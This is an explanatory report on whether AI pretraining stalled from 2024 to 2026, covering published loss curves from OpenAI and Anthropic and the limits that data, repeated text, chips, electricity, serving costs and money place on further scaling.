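A company may still have to choose between more pretraining and more reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could also use the delay to find better ways to train models.

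## Whether pretraining is still improving models

By late 2024, many observers thought AI companies were turning to reinforcement learning because pretraining had stopped improving models. Outsiders could judge this only from leaks, prices and finished products until OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining losses two years later. The losses suggest that OpenAI's base models did stall for a long time, and that both companies' base models have improved since.

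### The reports of a slowdown

On 9 November 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some staff thought Orion was not reliably better than GPT-4 at certain tasks, including coding. Within days, Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X that "there is no wall".

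These reports relied heavily on anonymous sources and did not make clear what had slowed. Loss might have fallen less than scaling laws predict, which would point to a problem with the laws or the training runs. Or loss might have fallen as predicted while testers noticed less benefit, which would raise the question of how useful a reduction in loss is.

GPT-4.5, the product of the Orion project, seemed to confirm the reports when OpenAI released it in February 2025. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* say each whole number in the GPT series stands for a 100-fold increment, so a half-step suggests about ten times the compute. Altman called the model giant and expensive, and warned that it wouldn't "crush benchmarks". In OpenAI's tests, it correctly answered 62.5% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. But it scored only 36.7% on the AIME mathematics competition,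 where the small reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3%. Developers paid 30 times as much for its input tokens as for GPT-4o's, and 15 times as much for its output tokens. OpenAI stopped offering it to developers in July 2025.

These results fit the earlier evidence on storage and reinforcement learning. A larger base model should know more facts but still do badly on competition mathematics without training in long reasoning. However, comparison with reasoning models made GPT-4.5's improvement look small for ten times the compute.

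GPT-4.5's published loss was 0.876, about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's. Under the original Chinchilla exponents, ten times the compute should remove about 30% of the reducible loss. The fall from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be that large only if the irreducible loss were near 0.80, and OpenAI has since trained models with losses well below that. Either GPT-4.5 improved less than the scaling law predicts for its compute, or its recipe had a higher irreducible loss than later ones. The change of tokenizer after GPT-4 may also make the improvement look smaller than it was, and the exponents come from general text rather than code.

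In November 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. The qualifier "widely deployed" matters because OpenAI did finish GPT-4.5. Consistent with the report, the base model of o3, released in April 2025, had practically the same loss as GPT-4o's, and Mowshowitz sees little change up to GPT-5.2. But bugs, unstable training or running costs can keep a new base model out of wide use, and none of these would show that scaling laws had stopped working.

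### What the critics claimed

Three prominent critics of scaling often appear together in accounts of this period, although they made quite different claims.

In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever said that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on. A year later, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the field was returning to an age of research, and that he doubted a further 100-fold increase in scale would transform everything. He then clarified on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

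Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, claimed that scaling up language models will never lead to human-level AI. He argued that text contains too little of what people and animals learn by watching and acting in the physical world. He wants AI to centre instead on systems that learn to predict the world in abstract terms. His claim could be true even if loss kept falling for decades and each new model were more useful than the last.

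In his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws are only observed regularities that might not last, and that lower loss does not amount to comprehension. In November 2024, he took the press reports as confirmation that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns. He also argues that no amount of scaling will stop them from making things up or make their reasoning reliable, and that fixing these problems will require combining neural networks with explicit symbolic rules.

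The scaling laws themselves predict diminishing returns, so evidence of diminishing returns contradicts the laws only if returns fell faster than the laws imply. A curve of falling loss can count against the claim that pretraining has stopped improving models, but it has almost no bearing on whether language models could ever match people.

### Google's account of Gemini 3

The first strong public evidence against the slowdown came from Google, which released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training. He wrote that the jump from version 2.5 to 3 was as big as the team had ever seen, with "no walls in sight".

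Google published no losses, model sizes or compute figures to support this claim, and it had an obvious interest in making it, but the benchmark results give it some support. Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the factual test, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's documentation describes Gemini 3 Pro as a new model rather than a modification of an earlier one, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and code teaches a model few new facts, so a gain of this size probably came mostly from a better base model.

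Gemini 3 was also evidence that OpenAI's difficulties were specific to OpenAI, since a general limit on pretraining should have held Google back too. That same month, The Information reported that Altman had praised Google's recent work on pretraining in a memo to staff, and that OpenAI was developing a model intended to fix bugs in the company's pretraining process.

### The bend in OpenAI's curve

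A year later, OpenAI published the losses that outsiders had not been able to see. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the company pointed to a steep acceleration in 2026. Its latest released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's code, and 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026.

Cotra and Denain measured the acceleration in an analysis for METR, fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. If t is the date and T the date of the break, the fitted loss is

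a − 0.022t before the break, and

a − 0.022T − 0.156(t − T) after it,

with time in years. The fitting procedure picks the starting level a, the two slopes and the break that together come closest to the data. The best break was in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before it and 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The unreleased model appears on METR's chart but played no part in the fit.

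OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, so the procedure estimates four numbers from about a dozen points, and the steep segment covers only nine months. Because the procedure also estimates where the break falls, it tends to place it where the contrast between the segments is greatest. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR therefore gives a range for the acceleration, about four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

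The straight line before 2026 is also only a rough fit to uneven progress. GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022, as Epoch AI assumes, loss fell by about 0.08 a year between the two models. If it dates from ChatGPT's release that November, the rate was about 0.24 a year, which is faster than in 2026. Apart from GPT-4.5, loss then barely fell for most of the three years after GPT-4. OpenAI may therefore have returned to a pace it had managed before, and the slow years may need explaining more than the recent pace does.

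Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 has a similar loss to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use, so some of the fall in 2026 only regained an earlier level. Counting only the lowest loss to date, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. That is still a fourfold acceleration, but at the bottom of METR's range.

### Catching up or speeding up

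gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that public information explains most of the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, close to the breakpoint, it produced a base model with the codename Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its earlier problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then scaled up quickly using computing power it already had. By gw's estimate, five to six months separate Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates put the length of a very large training run at three to four months, so there was enough time for another one.

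Some arithmetic shows how well this could work. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.149, or about 0.041 a year. The middle column gives the losses OpenAI would have had if its loss had fallen steadily at that rate.

| | Loss with steady progress | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.86 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.83 | 0.876 |
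| o3 (April 2025) | 0.83 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.76 | 0.761 |

OpenAI's researchers could have been finding improvements at a steady rate that only began to benefit its models in 2026. The chart would then show a sharp bend even though research never sped up.

gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR's report for leaving it out. The criticism seems fair, because the timing fits and The Information had reported the pretraining bugs a year before OpenAI published its curve. The account is less good at explaining why progress continued so quickly after Spud. A backlog of improvements can be applied only once, so the later gains must have come from further scaling, further research or improvements that OpenAI held back from the earlier run.

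The main rival explanation is faster research, with AI systems doing more of the work. The best evidence comes from Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR concluded that AI had probably driven much of the faster progress in Anthropic's benchmark scores, but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

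nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a simpler reading of Anthropic's scores. They sped up about a year after OpenAI's, which could mean that large-scale reinforcement learning simply started paying off later at Anthropic. Nobody credited AI assistants for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because they weren't good enough at the time. This concerns benchmark scores rather than loss, so it could be right about Anthropic without explaining OpenAI's curve.

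Part of the bend could also be an artifact of measurement. If OpenAI raised the share of code in its training text in 2026, loss on code would fall faster than general ability rose. Ivanov found little sign of such a problem in open models but didn't check OpenAI's. OpenAI also scored even GPT-3.5 on its current test set. That set may contain recent code written with the help of OpenAI's own models, and newer models might predict that code unusually well.

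Results over the next year should help distinguish these explanations. If OpenAI's loss falls by 0.156 a year from 0.732 in November 2026, it would reach 0.70 by about February 2027 and 0.68 by March. At the long-run average of 0.041 a year, it would reach those levels around September 2027 and early 2028. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear in this range. Lorica reports that Pachocki also thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing to them, could come as early as 2027. Deliberate delays would make this test unreliable, and Anthropic has already postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

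### Anthropic's smoother curve

A company that never stalled should show a smaller bend if gw is right. Anthropic's figures look roughly like that. As 机器之心 reports them, its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June. It then stayed at 0.279 through Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and had reached 0.250 by April 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the release of Fable 5.2 to 9 November, although 机器之心 at one point puts it in September. With the November date, the more recent models look like this:

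| Claude model | Date in 2026 | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Whether the loss curve turned steeply downwards in 2026, as 机器之心 describes, depends a lot on which models one counts. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, from April 2026. It then fell by 0.025 in the seven months to the unreleased November model, or 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier pace. Between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2, the best released model, it fell by only 0.013, so the acceleration is much less clear in the models that customers can use.

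Counting the unreleased model also mixes two kinds of date, because Anthropic may release a model well after training it. OpenAI's chart has the same problem, because it places models by release or evaluation date. METR was therefore sensible to leave the unreleased model out of its fit.

METR updated its analysis after Anthropic published its figures. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's was already falling.

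The same table has the most direct evidence that pretraining still makes models more capable. In November 2026, Anthropic had two models whose losses differed by 0.012, and the one with the lower loss scored 6.9 points higher on its index. Kaplan identifies the lower-loss model, which is unreleased, as the strongest model Anthropic uses internally. It may also have had newer or heavier reinforcement learning, so the better base model may not account for the whole gap.

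Two other models, Fable 5.2 and the unreleased August model, had nearly equal losses (0.237 and 0.238), but Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher. Anthropic seems to be gaining both from better base models and from better training after pretraining, but two pairs of models are far too few to tell which contributes more.

### Why ability did not bend with the loss

If lower loss makes models more capable, OpenAI's capability scores should have started rising faster in 2026 as well. METR found no such acceleration in Epoch AI's index or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe how they construct the MCI in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and say in the paper's full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

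Anthropic's index shows the mismatch in OpenAI's models clearly.

| | GPT-4o to o3 | o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | 11 months | 19 months |
| Fall in loss | 0.002 | 0.141 |
| Gain on the index | 22 points | 27 points |
| Gain per year | 24 points | 17 points |

OpenAI's models improved faster in the earlier period, when their loss was flat, than in the later one, when it fell by 0.141. This comparison is biased against pretraining because the earlier period includes the one-time jump from adding reasoning and the later one includes ten months before the break. Even so, there is little sign that the fall in loss made scores rise faster.

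In a research note of 5 December 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation. Techkoll summarises it as a hypothesis that models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, as well as in how well they predict text. Some models keep improving as they write more, by checking steps and trying other approaches, while others gain little. Getting better at using tokens can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. Both indices let models use tokens flexibly, so models with this skill score higher on them.

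As an invented example, suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year on an index. In 2025, 14 of those points come from better use of tokens and 1 from pretraining. In 2026, 7 come from better use of tokens and 8 from pretraining. The index rises at the same rate in both years, but the loss curve bends sharply.

A weakness of this explanation is that it requires one source of progress to slow down at about the time the other speeds up. That is somewhat plausible, because developers could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly only while it used little compute. A company with limited researchers and chips may also have moved some of them back to pretraining. METR's note doesn't establish that either happened at OpenAI. METR calls its notes unfinished updates, which get less review than its research reports and don't necessarily represent its views.

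Giving every model the same small limit on output tokens would test the hypothesis. If it is right, scores under that limit should track loss more closely and show a break in 2026. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that as loss falls, its models can do a wider range of tasks without writing out any reasoning, which is some evidence for the hypothesis.

The missing break could have other explanations too. Index points don't convert to units of loss at a fixed rate, so a steady rise in an index need not accompany a steady fall in loss. Nine months is also a short time to detect a change in a noisy index. And a trend that follows the best model from any company can miss a change at one of them, especially now that Anthropic's models often lead. Mowshowitz reads the loss figures as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating, but the indices don't yet support that reading for OpenAI.

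### Loss against date and loss against compute

The published curves plot loss against date, so they can't show whether pretraining improved because of more compute or better methods and data. Raschka takes OpenAI's figures as proof that pretraining is not plateauing, but would like to see loss plotted against training compute, a chart that neither company has published.

A rough calculation doesn't settle whether the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra required more training compute, because the result depends on the lowest possible loss. Suppose the Chinchilla exponents apply to OpenAI's code. If the lowest possible loss were 0.30, the fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take about six times as much effective compute. If it were 0.60, the same fall would take about 60 times as much. Efficiency gains of threefold a year, a common estimate, would have multiplied effective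 compute about 16-fold in the two and a half years between the models. Those gains could explain the whole improvement if the lowest possible loss were 0.30, but if it were 0.60, OpenAI would also have needed about four times as much training compute.

McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations suggests that better methods played a large role. But the statement gives only an upper limit, leaves out the largest models, and does not show how compute changed from one model to the next.

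Critics' claim that pretraining had stopped improving models was wrong in general, but nearly true of the base models OpenAI had in wide use from mid-2024 to late 2025. It is still unknown whether each additional unit of compute now improves a model less than the scaling laws predict. Answering that requires a series of models trained with the same recipe at different scales. Companies train such series when they plan a large model, but they have not published them for their current recipes.

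## Whether data, computing power or money will stop further scaling

Even if scaling laws hold, developers could run out of text, chips, electricity or money. This limit on inputs differs from a limit on returns, where a bigger training run lowers loss by less than the laws predict. The two are connected because diminishing returns mean that inputs have to keep multiplying for loss to keep falling.

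### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*. They estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. Assuming roughly four bytes per token and allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens (95% interval 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion).

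Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without harming a model, and that training on the same text several times could help as much as having up to three to five times more text. These two adjustments gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens at the time and were growing 2.4-fold a year, a rate at which they would reach 300 trillion in about four years. The researchers forecast that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028.

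How much text a training run needs depends heavily on how long the developer trains a model of a given size. This table uses the 6ND rule to compare the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter with 600, roughly the ratio for DeepSeek V4, a recent Chinese model.

| Training compute | Tokens per parameter | Training tokens | Unique text, if used four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 20 | 58 trillion | 14 trillion |
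| 10²⁷ | 600 | 316 trillion | 79 trillion |
| 10²⁹ | 20 | 577 trillion | 144 trillion |
| 10²⁹ | 600 | 3,162 trillion | 791 trillion |

The usable 10% to 40% of the indexed web is 51 to 204 trillion tokens. That is enough for a run of 10²⁷ operations, about the size of the largest known today. It is perhaps enough for a balanced run of 10²⁹ operations, but far too little for a run of that size at DeepSeek's ratio. Reinforcement learning eases the problem a little, because it uses compute but no web text.

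AI companies are also buying old books for training text, in orders of up to a million, according to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese-language report from July 2026. At 100,000 words each, a million books would hold about 125 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the effective stock. Such purchases can improve the quality of the training text but add little to its quantity.

The shortage is worse in some languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that images and video would add the equivalent of about 1,650 trillion tokens, but it's unclear how much of that would help a model with text.

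### What repeated text is worth

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for the value of training on the same text more than once. R passes over a collection are worth

1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15.4))

passes over fresh text of the same length. Four passes are worth about 3.7 fresh ones, 16 are worth 10.6, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value directly, by finding how much fresh text would give the same loss as a run with repeats. If four passes over 1 billion tokens give the same loss as 3.4 billion fresh tokens, for example, the 3 billion repeated tokens did the work of 2.4 billion, so each was worth 0.8 of a fresh one. In models of 23 to 361 million parameters, the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about

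2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, counting repeats. That is between five and six passes at the Chinchilla ratio and about ten at 300 tokens per parameter.

Repeating data can also make a model worse, which the 2023 formula doesn't allow for. About a quarter of the runs on repeated data that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than one pass over the same text. On their fitted curves, the loss with 1 billion unique tokens is lowest at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes, or about 10¹⁹ operations, and any further compute raises it. If the same proportions held for 100 trillion unique tokens, more compute would stop helping at about 10²⁹ operations.

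That extrapolation is only a rough guide, because it covers a factor of ten billion in compute and assumes that the training recipe never changes. The recipe matters a lot here. Vegesna and colleagues concluded that training on heavily repeated text calls for far larger models than the usual rules suggest. However, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that mixture-of-experts models, which many leading developers use, overfit to repeated text faster than ordinary ones.

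Small experiments can easily miss these effects. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that a test run and the full run may repeat the best text very different numbers of times, even with the same mixture. Suppose 10% of the training tokens come from a collection of 10 billion excellent tokens. A test run on 10 billion tokens uses only a tenth of the collection, while a full run on 10 trillion tokens goes through it 100 times.

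### Using worse text instead

A developer who is short of text can also filter it less strictly. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested this on random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The version it sampled has 240 trillion tokens, but a widely used strict filter leaves about 3.8 trillion. Even four passes over the filtered text would provide less than the 20 trillion tokens that a balanced model with a trillion parameters needs.

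The researchers trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. The unfiltered text gave the worst results for small training budgets, but it beat all five filtered versions for models with at least 330 million parameters that trained for long enough. Larger models even learned something from web pages whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order.

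Junk text did a lot of damage in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, but it is probably a problem mainly for networks short of capacity. In the filtering study, the smallest models also did better with most of the filters.

Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that training on all 240 trillion tokens would work better than training on a moderately filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a thousand times the largest known run. Strict filters therefore make sense for now, but developers can loosen them as compute grows, so the stock of useful text is larger for larger models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* similarly found that training on unfiltered text worked better than repeating strictly filtered text, and that a filter of intermediate strictness was probably best.

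### Text written by models

Synthetic text is the most promising but also the most disputed replacement for human text. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tested it in 2025 while developing its model Kimi K2. After training for ten passes over a set of factual text, a model answered about 24% of factual test questions correctly. After one pass over ten reworded versions of the same text, the figure was about 29%. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest a reason. Their networks could store facts that always appeared in the same words, but could hardly use them to answer questions.

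However, rewording a text adds no new facts. Synthetic text can contain something new when an outside check separates good output from bad, such as a program that verifies a proof or runs code. This works much better for mathematics and programming than for history.

The main argument against training on synthetic text is model collapse. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) describes a 2024 study in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lost the rare parts of the original data. If one document in 10,000 mentions a certain fact, a random sample of 10,000 documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out. The fact then can't reach the next model through the output of a model trained only on that sample.

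Developers don't have to train this way. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models did not collapse when synthetic text was added to the original data instead of replacing it. The growing share of synthetic text on new web pages is harder to avoid. The AI Downside cites a Pew study in which more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's launch showed signs of AI authorship. Text from before 2023 is unaffected, but the supply of new human text may be growing more slowly than the web.

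### The largest training runs

The highest estimate of training compute in Epoch AI's database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The previous highest estimate was about 5 × 10²⁶, for xAI's Grok 4. Our World in Data, which published the GPT-6 Astra figure, notes that about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

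PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would take about 109 days to do 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so the chip count is consistent with that total.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Spending grew about 3.5-fold a year, and the computing that chips do per dollar grew about 1.5-fold. OpenAI's training compute has grown more slowly lately. GPT-6 Astra used about 47 times as much as GPT-4, an increase of threefold a year.

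If fivefold growth resumed from GPT-6 Astra's level, runs would reach 10²⁹ operations in the second half of 2029. That agrees with a forecast, cited by Mohri and colleagues, that runs will reach that size by 2030.

Developers can't keep increasing training compute by training for longer. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI expects them to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027. Instead of planning a longer run, a developer would do better to start later, with better chips and methods. Once runs reach that limit, further growth in training compute must come from more or faster chips.

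### Chips and electricity up to 2030

The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a nine-month training run using all of Hyperion would perform 3.5 × 10²⁸ operations, 37 times GPT-6 Astra's compute. A run of 10²⁹ operations in the same time would need about 10.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times Hyperion's expected capacity.

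That looks achievable by 2030. *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that the capacity of the largest data centre grows 3.3-fold a year, though from only ten observations. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, with some loss of efficiency. Since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, they would have to start most of the sites by 2028.

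Whether there is enough electricity depends on how efficient chips become. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing fleet grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, while its computing capacity rose 17-fold, to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The power per H100-equivalent therefore fell from about 1.9 to 1.1 kilowatts. At 1.1 kilowatts, a run of 10²⁹ operations would need almost 12 gigawatts. If efficiency keeps improving at the same rate until the end of 2029, the same run would need less than 4 gigawatts.

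According to a Stanford University course page, energy is the binding constraint because energy capacity grows by only 15% a year while demand for compute grows by 310%. That comparison is too pessimistic because it leaves out improvements in computation per watt, and because AI companies can take a larger share of the electricity supply while their share is small. OpenAI's power use tripled in each of those two years. A 2024 study by Epoch AI, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, also found power to be the tightest constraint, but estimated that it would still allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030.

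The supply of chips may slow growth in another way. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while OpenAI's capacity has been growing fourfold. OpenAI has been able to grow faster than the supply because it uses a small share of the world's AI compute, an estimated 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. If their share was 45%, and all five grew fourfold a year while total supply grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it in less than two years. After that, their total compute could grow only as fast as the supply, and their training compute could grow faster only if they gave training a larger share of their chips.

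### Why models stayed small from 2023 to 2025

The cost of serving customers limited model size before the supply of text or electricity did. To generate a token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory. One read can serve many users at once, but each user's conversation also takes up memory. A larger model leaves less room for conversations, so each read serves fewer users and each user costs more to serve.

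The standard server of the period had eight H100 chips with 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Nvidia's newer NVL72 rack links 72 chips closely enough to work almost as one machine, with about 13,800 gigabytes. Suppose each conversation takes up 4 gigabytes.

| Memory for the parameters | Users per chip, 8-chip server | Users per chip, 72-chip rack |
|---|---|---|
| 400 GB | 7.5 | 47 |
| 560 GB | 2.5 | 46 |
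| 5,000 GB | model doesn't fit | 31 |

Making the model 40% larger cuts the number of users per chip by two thirds on the old server but makes almost no difference on the rack, where even a model of several trillion parameters is practical. The real difference would be smaller, because the speed of memory and arithmetic would also limit the number of users. Developers could also split a model across many servers, as DeepSeek did when it served its V3 model on groups of 320 chips, but the slower links between servers make this harder to do efficiently.

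Developers therefore had good reason to train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla balance recommends. The two invented models compared earlier, A with 100 billion parameters and B with 25 billion, have almost the same loss, but B trained on eight times as much text. Adding the compute for use to the compute for training gives these totals, in units of 10²⁴ operations:

| Tokens processed for users | Model A, training and use | Model B, training and use |
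|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 8 trillion | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 trillion | 21.2 | 7.4 |

Model A, the larger model, is cheaper until users have put 8 trillion tokens through it. A service with a billion users who each use 1,000 tokens a day would reach that total in eight days. After 100 days, Model A would have cost almost three times as much as Model B. But Model B needs more training text, so saving money on use makes the shortage of text worse.

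A shortage of chips also discouraged large pretraining runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10²⁷ operations would have taken at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. OpenAI needed those chips for customers and experiments, and reinforcement learning offered similar gains for much less compute. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total once experiments are included (*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*).

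These reasons explain why models stayed small without assuming that scaling laws failed. You expected no training run to reach 10²⁷ operations until 2027, but GPT-6 Astra came very close in 2026.

### What changed in 2026

By 2026, Nvidia's racks were available in large numbers, and Google's newest chips offered even more linked memory. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* reported an unconfirmed leak that GPT-6 Astra has about 10 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model would fill about three quarters of an NVL72 rack's memory and could not run on a single older server.

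OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, 2.5 times as much as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol on coding tasks, so it cost about the same at maximum effort and scored 2 points higher. On a broader set of tests, Astra scored the same as Sol but cost more, because its higher price outweighed the saving in tokens. A larger model can therefore be worth its higher price per token for only some kinds of work.

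Chips designed for serving models could lower costs further. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, reports that OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, processed more tokens per kilowatt than the commercial systems in a public benchmark. The main test used a model with only 120 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of the cost of serving the largest models.

Memory remains expensive. High-bandwidth memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, according to an estimate in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch AI posts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a rough estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. If that continues, developers will have to choose more often between serving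 customers and training larger models.

### Spending and revenue

At $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, GPT-6 Astra's training compute would cost about $1.3 billion. That is under 3% of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. The rest pays for serving customers, experiments and other models. OpenAI could therefore afford a final training run several times larger without new revenue by moving money from these other uses.

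OpenAI's total spending is harder to sustain. Its compute budget of $50 billion, about three times that of 2025, averages $12.5 billion a quarter. The Next Web reported revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so investors are paying for a large part of the growth in compute. The Wall Street Journal reported that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, much the same as two months earlier.

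Anthropic has also made very large commitments. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) mentions a compute bill of $750 billion in the company's draft filing to go public. Anthropic would take almost 19 years to spend that much at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, so it must expect its spending to grow a great deal.

Cloud companies pay for much of the construction. Epoch AI projects that the largest of them will spend $770 billion on capital investments in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. They rent computing power to many customers besides AI developers, but they will find it harder to justify this spending if the developers can't pay their bills.

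The cost of a frontier training run has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and growth at that rate will almost certainly end before 2030. If it continued for four years from GPT-6 Astra's level, a single run in 2030 would cost nearly $200 billion. If OpenAI's total compute budget grew at the same rate and stayed in proportion to its revenue, its annualised revenue would have to rise from $50 billion to about $7.5 trillion, roughly a quarter of the present US economy.

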